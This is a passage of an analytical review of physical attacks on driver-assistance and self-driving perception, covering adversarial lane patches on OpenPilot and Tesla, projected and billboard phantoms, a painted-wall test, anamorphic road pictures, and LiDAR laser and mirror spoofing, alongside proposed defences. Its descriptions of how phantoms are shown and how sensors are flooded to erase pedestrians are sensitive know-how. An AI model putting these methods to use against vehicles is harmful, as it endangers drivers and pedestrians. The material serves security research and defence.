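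The Camry test is evidence of what happens after lane detection fails, but it is not evidence that a patch on the road would cause the failure. The researchers never put a full-size patch in front of a moving car, because they had no access to a private test site. They also tested only one manufacturer's system. Patches computed for one version of OpenPilot's detector worked on other versions 63 per cent of the time on average. They could work much less often on another company's software, as was the case for stickers on signs.

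The Camry's other safety features did not help. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane data as the steering. The automatic emergency brakes never activated, and the forward-collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The attack also succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time against filters that clean up the camera image, when they were set to leave normal driving unharmed.

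### Can the driver take over in time?

Tesla's argument is correct in principle, since a driver can always turn the wheel. Sato and colleagues compared the 0.9 seconds the car took to reach the edge of its lane with a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the lowest value they found in official driving guidance, made up of 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and 0.75 to act. A driver who needs that long would still be reacting when the car reached the edge, but on an empty highway might have time to steer back before a crash.

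A similar comparison by Jing and colleagues is less convincing. They calculated that the Tesla needed 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers take to react to unexpected events. A car at 40 km/h travels 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds, so the figure fits a car already crossing the road at an angle of about 30 degrees. A car pointing straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared to move that far in the same time, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The whole swerve must have taken longer, so an alert driver would have more time to react than the paper suggests.

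Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, used simulation to test how much a driver's intervention helps. They ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 at 50 mph (80 km/h) behind other traffic and added steering errors of the size reported in earlier patch studies. Without any intervention, every run ended in an accident. They then added a simulated driver who steered back to the centre of the lane a fixed time after a warning sounded or the car came too close to a lane line.

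| Driver's reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | 77.5% |
| 1.5 seconds | 55.8% |
| 2.0 seconds | 58.1% |
| 2.5 seconds | 48.3% |
| 3.0 seconds | 52.5% |
| 3.5 seconds | 40.0% |

Each figure comes from about 120 runs, so the small rises between neighbouring rows may be chance, but the overall trend is clear. A very quick driver prevented about three-quarters of the accidents, and an average one about half. Emergency braking with an independent sensor, acting alone, prevented 41 per cent, because it sometimes stopped the car behind the vehicle ahead before the car left its lane. The Camry had no vehicle ahead of it, which may be one reason its brakes never acted.

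Safety features can also interfere with the driver. When Chen and colleagues attacked both steering and distance-keeping, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but adding emergency braking and limits on steering and speed commands reduced this to 50 to 52 per cent. They attributed the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver. Their results suggest another cause, because the driver with command limits but no emergency braking prevented only 38 per cent.

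Unlike the simulated driver, who never looked away, real drivers may be distracted or may not even recognise the hazard. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of images of a car approaching the patch under automatic steering, and asked at each point whether they would take over. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25 per cent chose to take over before the attack took effect. With the two less visible patterns, under 15 per cent chose to take over at 2.5 seconds before the car reached the lane edge, about the same as with a plain road patch. Sato and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

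The dashboard is also an unreliable guide to whether a car can perceive lane markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving, on roads nobody had tampered with, in 13 commercial models from three manufacturers. They estimated that the display reported lost lane markings in only 47 per cent of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. A false line could be even harder to warn about, because the software may detect it with high confidence, and the display would then accurately report that the software had detected a lane.

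A driver is therefore a partial safeguard, and is most effective when already alert with both hands on the wheel. A driverless taxi lacks this safeguard but usually has other sources of information. Sato and colleagues suggest checking the lanes the camera detects against LiDAR or a stored, detailed map. Both are common in driverless vehicles but were not common in ordinary cars when they wrote. They warn that small errors in the car's estimated position would also cause mismatches and therefore false alarms.

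### Tests on newer systems

Lane-keeping assistance has become common since the Tesla tests. Yang and colleagues cite figures showing that its share of new American vehicles rose from 1.4 per cent in model year 2015 to 86.3 per cent in 2023. Even without an attacker, faded or inconsistent markings repeatedly caused systems to switch off or cars to leave their lanes in road studies cited in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025).

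A newer attack creates false lane lines with sunlight instead of paint or stickers on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), in a version published in 2026, describes how sunlight passing through gaps in an object on private land leaves bright strips inside the object's shadow. The strips misled three lane detectors and sent OpenPilot off course in up to 100 per cent of simulated runs. On a real road, a car fitted with Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, left its lane and hit a barrier. In a survey, 83.6 per cent of participants did not notice the pattern. The attack works only while the sun is in the right position, and software that tracked lines over time rejected 58.5 to 68 per cent of the false ones.

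Some newer systems use their cameras to map the surrounding road as they drive. This removes the need for an expensive stored map, but it also removes an independent check on the cameras. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that such models tend to draw both sides of a road with the same shape. At a fork, a bright light or printed patch beside the road can hide the signs that one side bends away, causing the model to draw a straight road.

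On a test vehicle, the light hid the turn in all eight scenes and the patch hid it in seven. The model missed the turn in one scene even without an attack, and in another test it made the same mistake when a passing vehicle blocked the view. Making a turn appear too early was harder, and worked in three scenes with the light and two with the patch. The researchers measured errors in the map but did not let the vehicle drive by it. Retraining the model on more asymmetrical roads reduced the effect.

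They also attacked VAD, an end-to-end model, meaning a single trained system that turns camera images into a driving path. Across 100 recorded scenes, the average error in its planned path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 to 3.71 metres. This suggests that replacing separate lane detection with end-to-end learning does not remove the weakness. However, because the scenes were recorded, the test was not closed-loop.

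Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, found that standard lane-detection scores did not reflect how robust a detector was when it was steering a car. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on end-to-end systems, and adds some in simulation.

The effect also differs between models. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printed patches increased frontal collisions in the paths planned by several end-to-end models, but none of those paths left the road or entered the wrong lane. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that, with no attacker present, a recent OpenPilot model in closed-loop simulation had lateral failures 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it hit something ahead, partly because it cannot turn at intersections. None of these newer studies drove a car using its manufacturer's current lane-keeping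 system over deliberately altered markings. The Tesla experiments therefore remain the most direct evidence about a commercial car, although their software is now eight years old.

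## Projected, displayed and painted phantoms

Stickers and road patches exploit quirks in how a particular model processes an image. An attacker can also show a car an ordinary picture of something it should react to, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road or a stop sign on a video screen. Researchers call the picture a phantom if the vehicle treats it as real even though it has no depth. Phantoms have made a commercial Tesla brake, whereas the tests described above, which showed commercial cars altered and false signs, recorded only what the cars displayed.

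### Why a flat picture can pass for an object

Camera images are flat, so a photograph of a pedestrian and a photograph of a life-size picture of one can contain nearly the same shapes, edges and colours, which are what a detector learns to match. If the training photographs include no projections labelled as fake, nothing in training penalises the detector for classifying a projected figure as a pedestrian. It need not learn to check whether the figure stands up from the road, whether a sign's surface is metal or leaves, or whether a stop sign belongs in the corner of an advertisement.

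*bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that leading object detectors ignored a road sign's colour and surroundings. So did the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial device that reads road signs and warns the driver. An attacker could therefore embed a road sign in the design of a printed advertisement.

Advertisers can create phantoms by accident. Futurism describes a driver whose Tesla kept braking in 2021 on a stretch of road with no stop sign, because the car was detecting a giant one printed on a billboard. In one video, it slowed from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a full stop with Autopilot on. A developer can learn from a case like this because the billboard stays up and many cars pass it, whereas an attacker's phantom may appear once, for half a second.

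Phantoms also avoid a weakness of sticker attacks on signs, where a pattern computed on one model often fails on another. Any detector that recognises real stop signs will probably recognise a good picture of one, so the attacker needs no copy of the model. But people recognise the picture too, so the attacker has to show it briefly, put it where drivers are unlikely to look, or count on them to dismiss it as a picture.

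### Tests on a Tesla and a Mobileye device

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested phantoms on two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Mobileye 630 and the Tesla Model X's Autopilot (hardware generations 2.5 and 3). Paganini (2020) reproduced the researchers' summary of their first tests, which has the same title and adds the lane-line result below.

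| System | Picture | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, hardware 2.5 | Pedestrian projected onto the road | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph (29 to 23 km/h) |
| Tesla, hardware 2.5 | Lane lines projected onto the road | Crossed the yellow line towards the oncoming lane |
| Tesla, hardware 3 | Stop sign within a video advertisement | Stopped in the middle of the road |
| Mobileye 630 | Projected road sign | Gave the driver a false notification |
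| Mobileye 630 | Road sign within a video advertisement | Gave the driver a false notification |

The researchers ran the projection tests at night, when the pictures were visible, and closed the road for the pedestrian test. *Demo*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes the billboard test. They inserted a stop sign into 500 milliseconds of an ordinary restaurant advertisement, played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and drove towards it with Autopilot on. The sign appeared in the upper left corner of the screen, and the car stopped.

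To measure how long a phantom had to last, they projected stop signs for different lengths of time onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla, which detected every sign that stayed up for more than 416 milliseconds. An eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. A camera that records thirty images a second would capture about twelve images in 416 milliseconds and about four in an eighth of a second. A developer could make the car wait longer before accepting a sign, but it would then react later to real signs too. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car travels more than seven metres in 416 milliseconds.

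The billboard test is good evidence that a brief picture can stop a commercial car, but weaker evidence that roadside advertising could do the same. A real billboard is larger, farther away and off to one side, and the researchers demonstrated the effect but did not report a success rate. In the pedestrian test, the car slowed by only 4 mph.

The Model X braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid pedestrian where the picture was. Nassi and colleagues inferred from the car's behaviour that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy of braking when the camera alone detected an obstacle, but Tesla did not confirm this.

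### The makers' replies

Neither company accepted that the first tests had exposed a vulnerability. According to the researchers in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", and that its system had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it, as it should. This defence is reasonable for a device that only informs the driver, who can check the sign, but it would be a poor one for a system that brakes by itself.

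Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function, which changed the car's configuration. The researchers replied that this had not affected the braking for the pedestrian or the steering into the oncoming lane. They left the stop-sign test out of their paper. After the later billboard test, Tesla told them that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

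*How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, argued that the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably to deliberate attempts to confuse it. When the car followed the false lane lines, the driver braked and took over, as Tesla's instructions require. But the article warned that many drivers do not pay that much attention, and that future cars may have no driver to take over.

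### A committee to detect phantoms

Nassi and colleagues proposed a filter, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera. When a detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine one aspect of it:

- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in that place, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out.
- **Surface:** whether the sign has a plausible face, or shows bricks or leaves through the picture.
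- **Light:** whether its brightness is normal, since a projected sign usually emits more light than a real one reflects.
- **Depth:** how parts of the image shift between frames as the car moves, since near objects shift more than distant ones.

A fifth network combines their outputs and classifies the sign as real or fake. A single large network might learn to rely almost entirely on brightness, and an attacker could then defeat it by dimming the picture. Training the four networks separately makes the final decision depend on several clues. The depth check works best for pedestrians and cars, because a real sign is flat, just as a phantom one is.

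Nassi and colleagues report that the committee recognised 99.4 per cent of phantoms at a setting where it rejected no real signs. A single network trained on the same task recognised 97.6 per cent at the equivalent setting. The committee took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign, which is fast enough for a moving car. It was also more resistant than any of its members alone to eight attacks designed to fool it.

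The researchers collected images of real signs by driving through city streets at night, and images of phantoms by driving past pictures projected onto nine surfaces. They kept a fifth of these images for testing. The result is therefore good evidence about new images of similar scenes, but much weaker evidence about daylight or video billboards, and it does not cover pedestrians.

The finding that the filter rejected no real signs should also be treated with caution, because the researchers chose the setting that produced it. The test set held 5,108 real and fake images in total. Even if all of them had shown real signs, zero rejections would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the filter rejects fewer than about one real sign in 1,700.

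Suppose the true rate is far lower, at one in 10,000, and a million cars each pass 50 signs a day. The filter would reject 5,000 real signs daily. Many of those cars would get another chance to recognize the sign a moment later, but some would miss it completely. If attackers showed ten phantoms a day across the same fleet, nearly all the signs the filter rejected would be real.

### The painted wall

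A picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer who makes popular science videos, drove a Tesla Model Y towards a foam wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. NDTV reports that he set Autopilot to 40 mph. The car went through the wall. A Lexus fitted with LiDAR, which measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is painted on it, stopped in front of it.

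The test drew several objections. George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*, notes that Autopilot appeared to be off in parts of the video, that Rober had used several takes, and that Luminar, the LiDAR company that supplied the Lexus, had promoted the result. Tesla supporters also complained that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system, which also requires driver supervision.

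Rober then released unedited footage. According to ZME Science, it showed that Autopilot had been active but appeared to switch off just before the impact. Sportskeeda (2025) quotes him as saying that it switched off 17 frames before the impact and that his feet were off the pedals. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last about 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels ten metres. Even with hard braking, the car needs about twice that distance to stop, so Autopilot had already failed to react in time when it switched off.

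Another video maker, Kyle Paul, responded to the complaint about FSD by repeating the test twice with FSD on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes the first repeat, and Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* describes the second.

| Test | Car and hardware | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
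| Paul, first repeat | Model Y, hardware 3 | FSD 12.5 | Driver had to brake in every run |
| Paul, first repeat | Cybertruck, hardware 4 | FSD 13 | Stopped in every run |
| Paul, second repeat | 2022 Model Y, hardware 3 | FSD 12.6 | Failed all three runs, driving through the wall in the last |
| Paul, second repeat | 2024 Model Y, hardware 4 | FSD 13.2 | Stopped in every run |

The first comparison did not control for lighting. The Cybertruck made its runs in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit, and Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions complaints that the different light could have affected the result. A painted daytime sky is easier to pick out against a darkening sky. The second repeat compared two hardware generations of the same car model, which makes a real improvement more likely. But the newer car had both better cameras and newer software, so the test cannot separate their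 effects.

FSD uses cameras alone, and with newer hardware and software it stopped every time, which also weakens a common explanation of Rober's result. The Autopian's *Watch A Tesla And A Lidar-Equipped Car* argued that almost any car without LiDAR would have failed, because cameras capture only flat images. But a moving camera can obtain depth from the way a scene changes. On a real road, nearby markings sweep past while distant trees barely move, whereas everything painted on a wall grows at the same rate as the car approaches.

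Most commentators added that nobody meets a painted wall in traffic. That is a fair reason not to judge Tesla's everyday safety by the video, but an attacker could still build such a wall. A few runs against one amateur's painting also don't show how the newer cars would respond to a picture that an attacker had improved after watching them stop.

### Pictures that appear upright from one position

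Street artists have long painted pavements with anamorphic art, which is distorted so that it appears three-dimensional from one place. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used this technique to design road pictures that look stretched from most positions but resemble a vehicle from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. Painted pictures, unlike projected ones, do not need darkness.

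The researchers tested the pictures only in simulation. They optimised each one on one public detector and tried it on four others, so these were black-box transfer attacks. The pictures began to fool detectors within about ten metres, and under the best conditions the success rate reached 100 per cent before the simulated car came within seven metres. The researchers scored each attack between 0 and 1 for how consistently it worked from three to nine metres. The score was 0.71 in sunshine, 0.63 at night and 0.56 in rain. Scores varied more between detectors, from 0.27 to 0.71.

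These rates measure how often the detector reported a false object in a camera frame, not how often a car braked. The danger comes from a car suddenly losing speed in front of a following vehicle, and the short range limits how much speed it can lose, unless its software keeps braking for an object it no longer detects. A car at 40 mph that braked hard from eight metres away would still be doing about 31 mph when it reached the picture. Shuvo and Hossain argue that the short range makes the attack more dangerous, because a car at 30 to 40 mph has only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to respond. That would be true of a real obstacle, but a car can drive over a painted one.

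In a separate network simulation, the deceived car broadcast emergency warnings to nearby vehicles. The extra messages congested the channel, and with 120 vehicles the worst-case age of safety information rose from 170 to 321 milliseconds. Cars that share warnings could therefore spread a phantom's effects to vehicles that never passed it. Nobody has reported testing these pictures with a commercial car on a real road.

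### Brake or ignore

A car that detects a possible pedestrian has to act before it can be certain. Let p be the probability that the person is real, H the harm of hitting a person and B the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice whenever

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is a thousand times B, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1 per cent. A car that follows this rule will brake for many things that are probably not people, so an attacker only needs a picture that keeps p above that threshold.

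Even an accurate filter may not make it safe for a car to ignore suspected phantoms, because real pedestrians are far more common. Suppose that one in a million pedestrians a car detects is a phantom, and that a filter flags 99.4 per cent of phantoms and one in 10,000 real people. Among a million detections, it would flag about one phantom and 100 people. A flagged detection would still be a real person 99 per cent of the time, so the car should brake anyway. Ignoring flagged detections would be justified only if the filter flagged fewer than about one real person in a billion. These inputs are invented, but the result would be similar for any rare attack if ignoring a real hazard could cause serious harm.

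Nassi accepted this trade-off in the WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted. He said that a car that ignored anything its other sensors didn't confirm would probably have some accidents, and that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price". Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, replied that vehicles with LiDAR had already solved the problem. An independent depth measurement makes a filter much stronger against a flat image of a pedestrian, but it helps less against a false stop sign on a screen, because the screen gives the sensor a real flat surface to measure.

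Tesla's record gives some idea of how much harm needless braking does in ordinary traffic. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation over 354 complaints of unexpected braking, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). When it closed the case in June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, or one for every 27 cars, but no crashes or injuries, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) adds that reports to the agency fell to 19 in 2025, after Tesla updated its software in early 2022.

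Missing a real object has had worse consequences. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust that impaired the cameras. In some crashes the agency reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two investigations cover different functions and fleets, so their rates are not comparable, but they support a policy of braking when in doubt.

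However, the reassuring braking record comes from events that no attacker timed. In most of them the following driver had room to react, as is usual in driving. An attacker can wait until a lorry is following closely, or choose a wet bend, and B is then much larger than its average in the fleet's data. If the phantom appears far enough away, the car could limit the danger by slowing gently while it gathers more evidence. But an attacker who only wants to delay a driverless taxi can still do so by leaving the picture in place.

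## Laser interference with LiDAR

LiDAR can expose many of the phantoms described above, but it relies on laser light from its surroundings, and an attacker can supply some of that light. Using lasers or ordinary mirrors, researchers have made self-driving test vehicles stop for nonexistent objects and, in one case, drive into a real object.

### Distance from time

A LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and waits for the reflection. If the reflection arrives after a time t, the distance to the surface is

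d = ct / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a pedestrian 30 metres away and return. If the reflection arrives 67 nanoseconds later, the sensor measures a distance 10 metres greater. The sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that software searches for cars, people and other objects.

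Many sensors keep only one return per pulse, generally the strongest. Reflected light is weak, so a laser aimed at the sensor can easily be stronger, and the sensor then calculates the distance from the false pulse. This changes the measured distance but not the direction, so each false point lies somewhere along the line the sensor was measuring.

In an injection attack, the attacker times false laser pulses so that the resulting points form the shape of a car or a wall. In a removal attack, the attacker moves a real object's points, either scattering them at random or placing them so close to the sensor that it discards them as unreliable. Injecting a chosen shape requires precise timing, because an error of 7 nanoseconds displaces a point by about a metre. Removal is easier because almost any wrong distance works.

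### From ten false points to thousands

The first attack, in 2015, recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. The false object could appear only in the direction of the attacker's device, and no closer to the sensor than that device. In 2017 another team made false points appear closer than its device by predicting when the sensor would fire next, but it injected only about ten points. The team also dazzled the sensor with a steady laser, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists the defences the team proposed, including sensors with overlapping views and pulses with random directions and shapes.

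A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points. Attackers who could inject far fewer had to exploit weaknesses in the software that interprets the point cloud. In 2019 researchers with full knowledge of a detector reported a 75 per cent success rate with an optimised pattern of about 60 points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used 200 points and did not need to know how the detector worked. They also proposed checking whether laser beams pass through the space where a detected car should be. A solid car would block them, so if they pass through, the car is probably false.

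By 2023 attackers could inject thousands of points. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a 2023 system, PLA-LiDAR, that could create and hide objects. Another team removed about 4,000 points by moving them closer than the sensor's minimum distance, which was enough to hide a pedestrian.

Most of these laser attacks targeted the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model that fires one laser at a time on a predictable schedule. Their results were therefore weak evidence about newer products.

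### Tests on nine commercial sensors

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine commercial LiDARs, three older and six newer. They presented the work in 2024 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference.

Manufacturers had given all six newer sensors one of two features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other. With timing randomisation, the sensor varies the interval between its pulses. An attacker cannot predict the next pulse and so cannot choose where a false point will appear. On the five sensors measured, the variation could misplace a false point by a maximum of 5 to 191 metres, depending on the model. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor sends coded pulses (apparently pairs separated by a particular gap) and rejects returns without the right code.

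The researchers first improved on earlier attacks by injecting more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to draw recognisable cars, people or lettering. An attacker with that much control would not need to exploit a weakness in the detector. But the researchers could inject a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. They could not do so even on the VLP-32c, an older model with neither feature, because it fires two lasers at once and the false points therefore came in pairs at the same distance.

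For removal, they fired pulses at the sensor faster than it was taking measurements, so some false light arrived during every measurement, whatever the sensor's schedule.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | Could the attacker inject a chosen shape? | Points removed in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | Yes | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | No | 72.2% |
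| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | No | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | No | 91.3% |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | No | 24.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | No | 2.1% |

The Helios figure is low mainly because the sensor has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part, where cars and people appear, the rate was similar to that of the other sensors. The attack barely affected a seventh sensor, made by Ouster, but only because the researchers had no laser of a suitable wavelength. In an outdoor test, the flood made five cars disappear for more than ten seconds from the output of a detector used in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

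Timing randomisation thus blocked the injection of chosen shapes but not removal attacks, while fingerprinting largely blocked both. Neither feature guarantees that software will ignore the false points that remain. The researchers simulated false cars whose points were scattered by the timing errors they had measured. A common detector reported them as cars 16 per cent of the time on average when trained on Waymo's data, and every time when trained on nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The nuScenes-trained version reported a car from as few as ten points. A developer who buys a sensor with timing randomisation therefore has to test it together with the detector.

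The fingerprinted sensor also accepted about a hundred false points, because some pulses matched its code by chance. In simulation, an attack using a hundred correctly placed points succeeded only 3 per cent less often, on average, than one using a complete false car. A more complex code would let fewer false points through, but it would need more pulses. The sensor would then have to either emit more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or put less power into each pulse, which would shorten its range.

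### Attacks on moving vehicles

Keeping a laser on a passing car is much harder than aiming it at a sensor on a bench. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at NDSS in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reviewed eight earlier physical studies, five of which used only stationary targets. The fastest approaching target moved at 5 km/h, with the attacker at most 10 metres away, and nobody had attacked a vehicle while driving software was controlling it.

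The researchers built a roadside device that located a vehicle's LiDAR from up to 110 metres away, followed it and aimed automatically. They tested on a private road whether the device could hide a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards the pedestrian at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The researchers measured the attack's success from 70 metres away.

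The researchers used two newer sensors. The flooding method from the earlier study worked on the Livox Horizon despite its timing randomisation. The Hesai AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, so the researchers developed a stronger version of the method, which used partial knowledge of the sensor's scanning schedule to concentrate the pulses on the target area. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian with and without the attack. The attack figures are for a car travelling at 60 km/h.

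| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, the attack made the software miss the pedestrian nearly every time between 10 and 40 metres, a range in which it never missed the pedestrian otherwise. Higher speeds did not make the attack less successful.

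The AT128 result is weaker than its success rates suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so there is no sign that the attack worked at that distance. The researchers attribute the attack's decline at shorter range to their device, which fired only when it detected the sensor's own light and sometimes failed to detect it. The attack had a clear effect beyond 40 metres. In stationary tests, the stronger method removed at least 96 per cent of points in a limited area on two fingerprinted sensors, whereas simple flooding had removed at most 20 per cent. Fingerprinting therefore makes removal harder but does not prevent it.

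A car travelling at 60 km/h must detect a pedestrian more than 20 metres away to stop in time. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at that speed, excluding reaction time. If the software first detects a pedestrian in the lane at 20 metres and the car begins to brake half a second later, it will have covered more than eight metres before braking and will hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

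The researchers also injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, using the older VLP-32c. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away, and fewer at other distances.

A person was driving in all of these tests, so the tests measured perception and not the car's response. The closed-loop test used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c, driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. When the laser removed the inflatable car's points, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for an injected wall and stayed stopped while the attack continued.

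This is direct evidence that the attack can succeed against a complete driving system, but the test used a low-speed vehicle with a first-generation sensor and simple object detection. The removal results at 60 km/h came from newer sensors that were not guiding a vehicle. It is reasonable to infer from both results that an attack could cause a crash at 60 km/h, but nobody has demonstrated one.

The attacker needed a straight, flat road and had to know the height of the target's LiDAR. According to the slides for Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' talk, the device cost about $2,300 and its supporting laboratory equipment another $10,000, and the engineering effort was high. Throwing rocks would be a cheaper way to hurt passengers, but the researchers argue that a laser attack makes the technology itself appear to fail, which could appeal to someone trying to damage a company's reputation. The beam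 is also invisible to people.

The researchers did not attack a commercial driverless taxi, and they acknowledged that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. They informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies before publishing. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

### Mirrors

Fingerprinting tells a sensor whether a pulse is its own, but not whether the pulse travelled in a straight line. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, exploited this with flat mirrors that cost about $60 in total. If a pulse hits a mirror, bounces to another object and returns the same way, the sensor calculates

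d = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

When a mirror reflects the laser beam onto an object, the LiDAR places the object in the direction of the mirror, at the combined distance from sensor to mirror and from mirror to object. For example, if the mirror is 5 metres from the sensor and the object is 6 metres from the mirror, a false object appears 11 metres away, behind the mirror. The reflected object can be the approaching car itself.

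The researchers placed mirrors beside a turn and let Autoware drive a Kia Soul through it at 8 km/h. With a larger mirror area, the software classified the reflection as a car with 74 per cent confidence. The Kia stopped in every successful attack, although the paper does not report how many attempts failed. Depending on the mirror's angle, the reflection appeared well before the turn or so late that the car braked sharply mid-turn. In simulation at about 25 km/h, a following vehicle rear-ended the car.

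A mirror can also hide an object by diverting the pulses that would have reached it. A mirror placed in front of a traffic cone four metres from the test car removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle tested. The pulses hit the ground elsewhere, so the software classified the space as free road. This is worse than a gap in the data, which the software might treat as a warning. The demonstration is limited because the car was parked and the mirror stood in its path, where a camera or another sensor might have detected it.

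A mirror is cheaper than the laser device and requires no tracking, electronics or knowledge of the sensor, but the attacker cannot control it once it is in place. The false object appears only within a certain range of positions, and the tests on a real car covered only low speeds.

### Defences

A removal attack that floods the sensor leaves a distinctive cloud of random points, so it should not be difficult to detect. Recovering the hidden object is harder. Ordinary filters that delete isolated points remove some of the noise, but they cannot restore the object because the attack has replaced its points.

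Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, looked for the object at an earlier stage, in the light signal the LiDAR records. For each pulse, the sensor records how the light it receives varies over time, picks out a peak and normally discards the rest. During an attack, the true reflection remains in the recording as a weaker peak. Many modern sensors also measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern in every direction measured, while true reflections arrive at different times from different objects. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise and delete the attacker's peaks.

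The researchers tested the method on a LiDAR they had built with a major supplier. It recovered 92 per cent of the vehicles an attack had erased in stationary scenes, and 73 per cent in driving scenes at up to about 30 km/h. The researchers had trained the network only on simulated attacks, so its success on a real sensor is good evidence that the method generalises. But they could not repeat the driving scenes without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the missed vehicles the detector would have missed anyway. The method needs the full recording, which most sensors discard, so manufacturers would have to change their products to use it.

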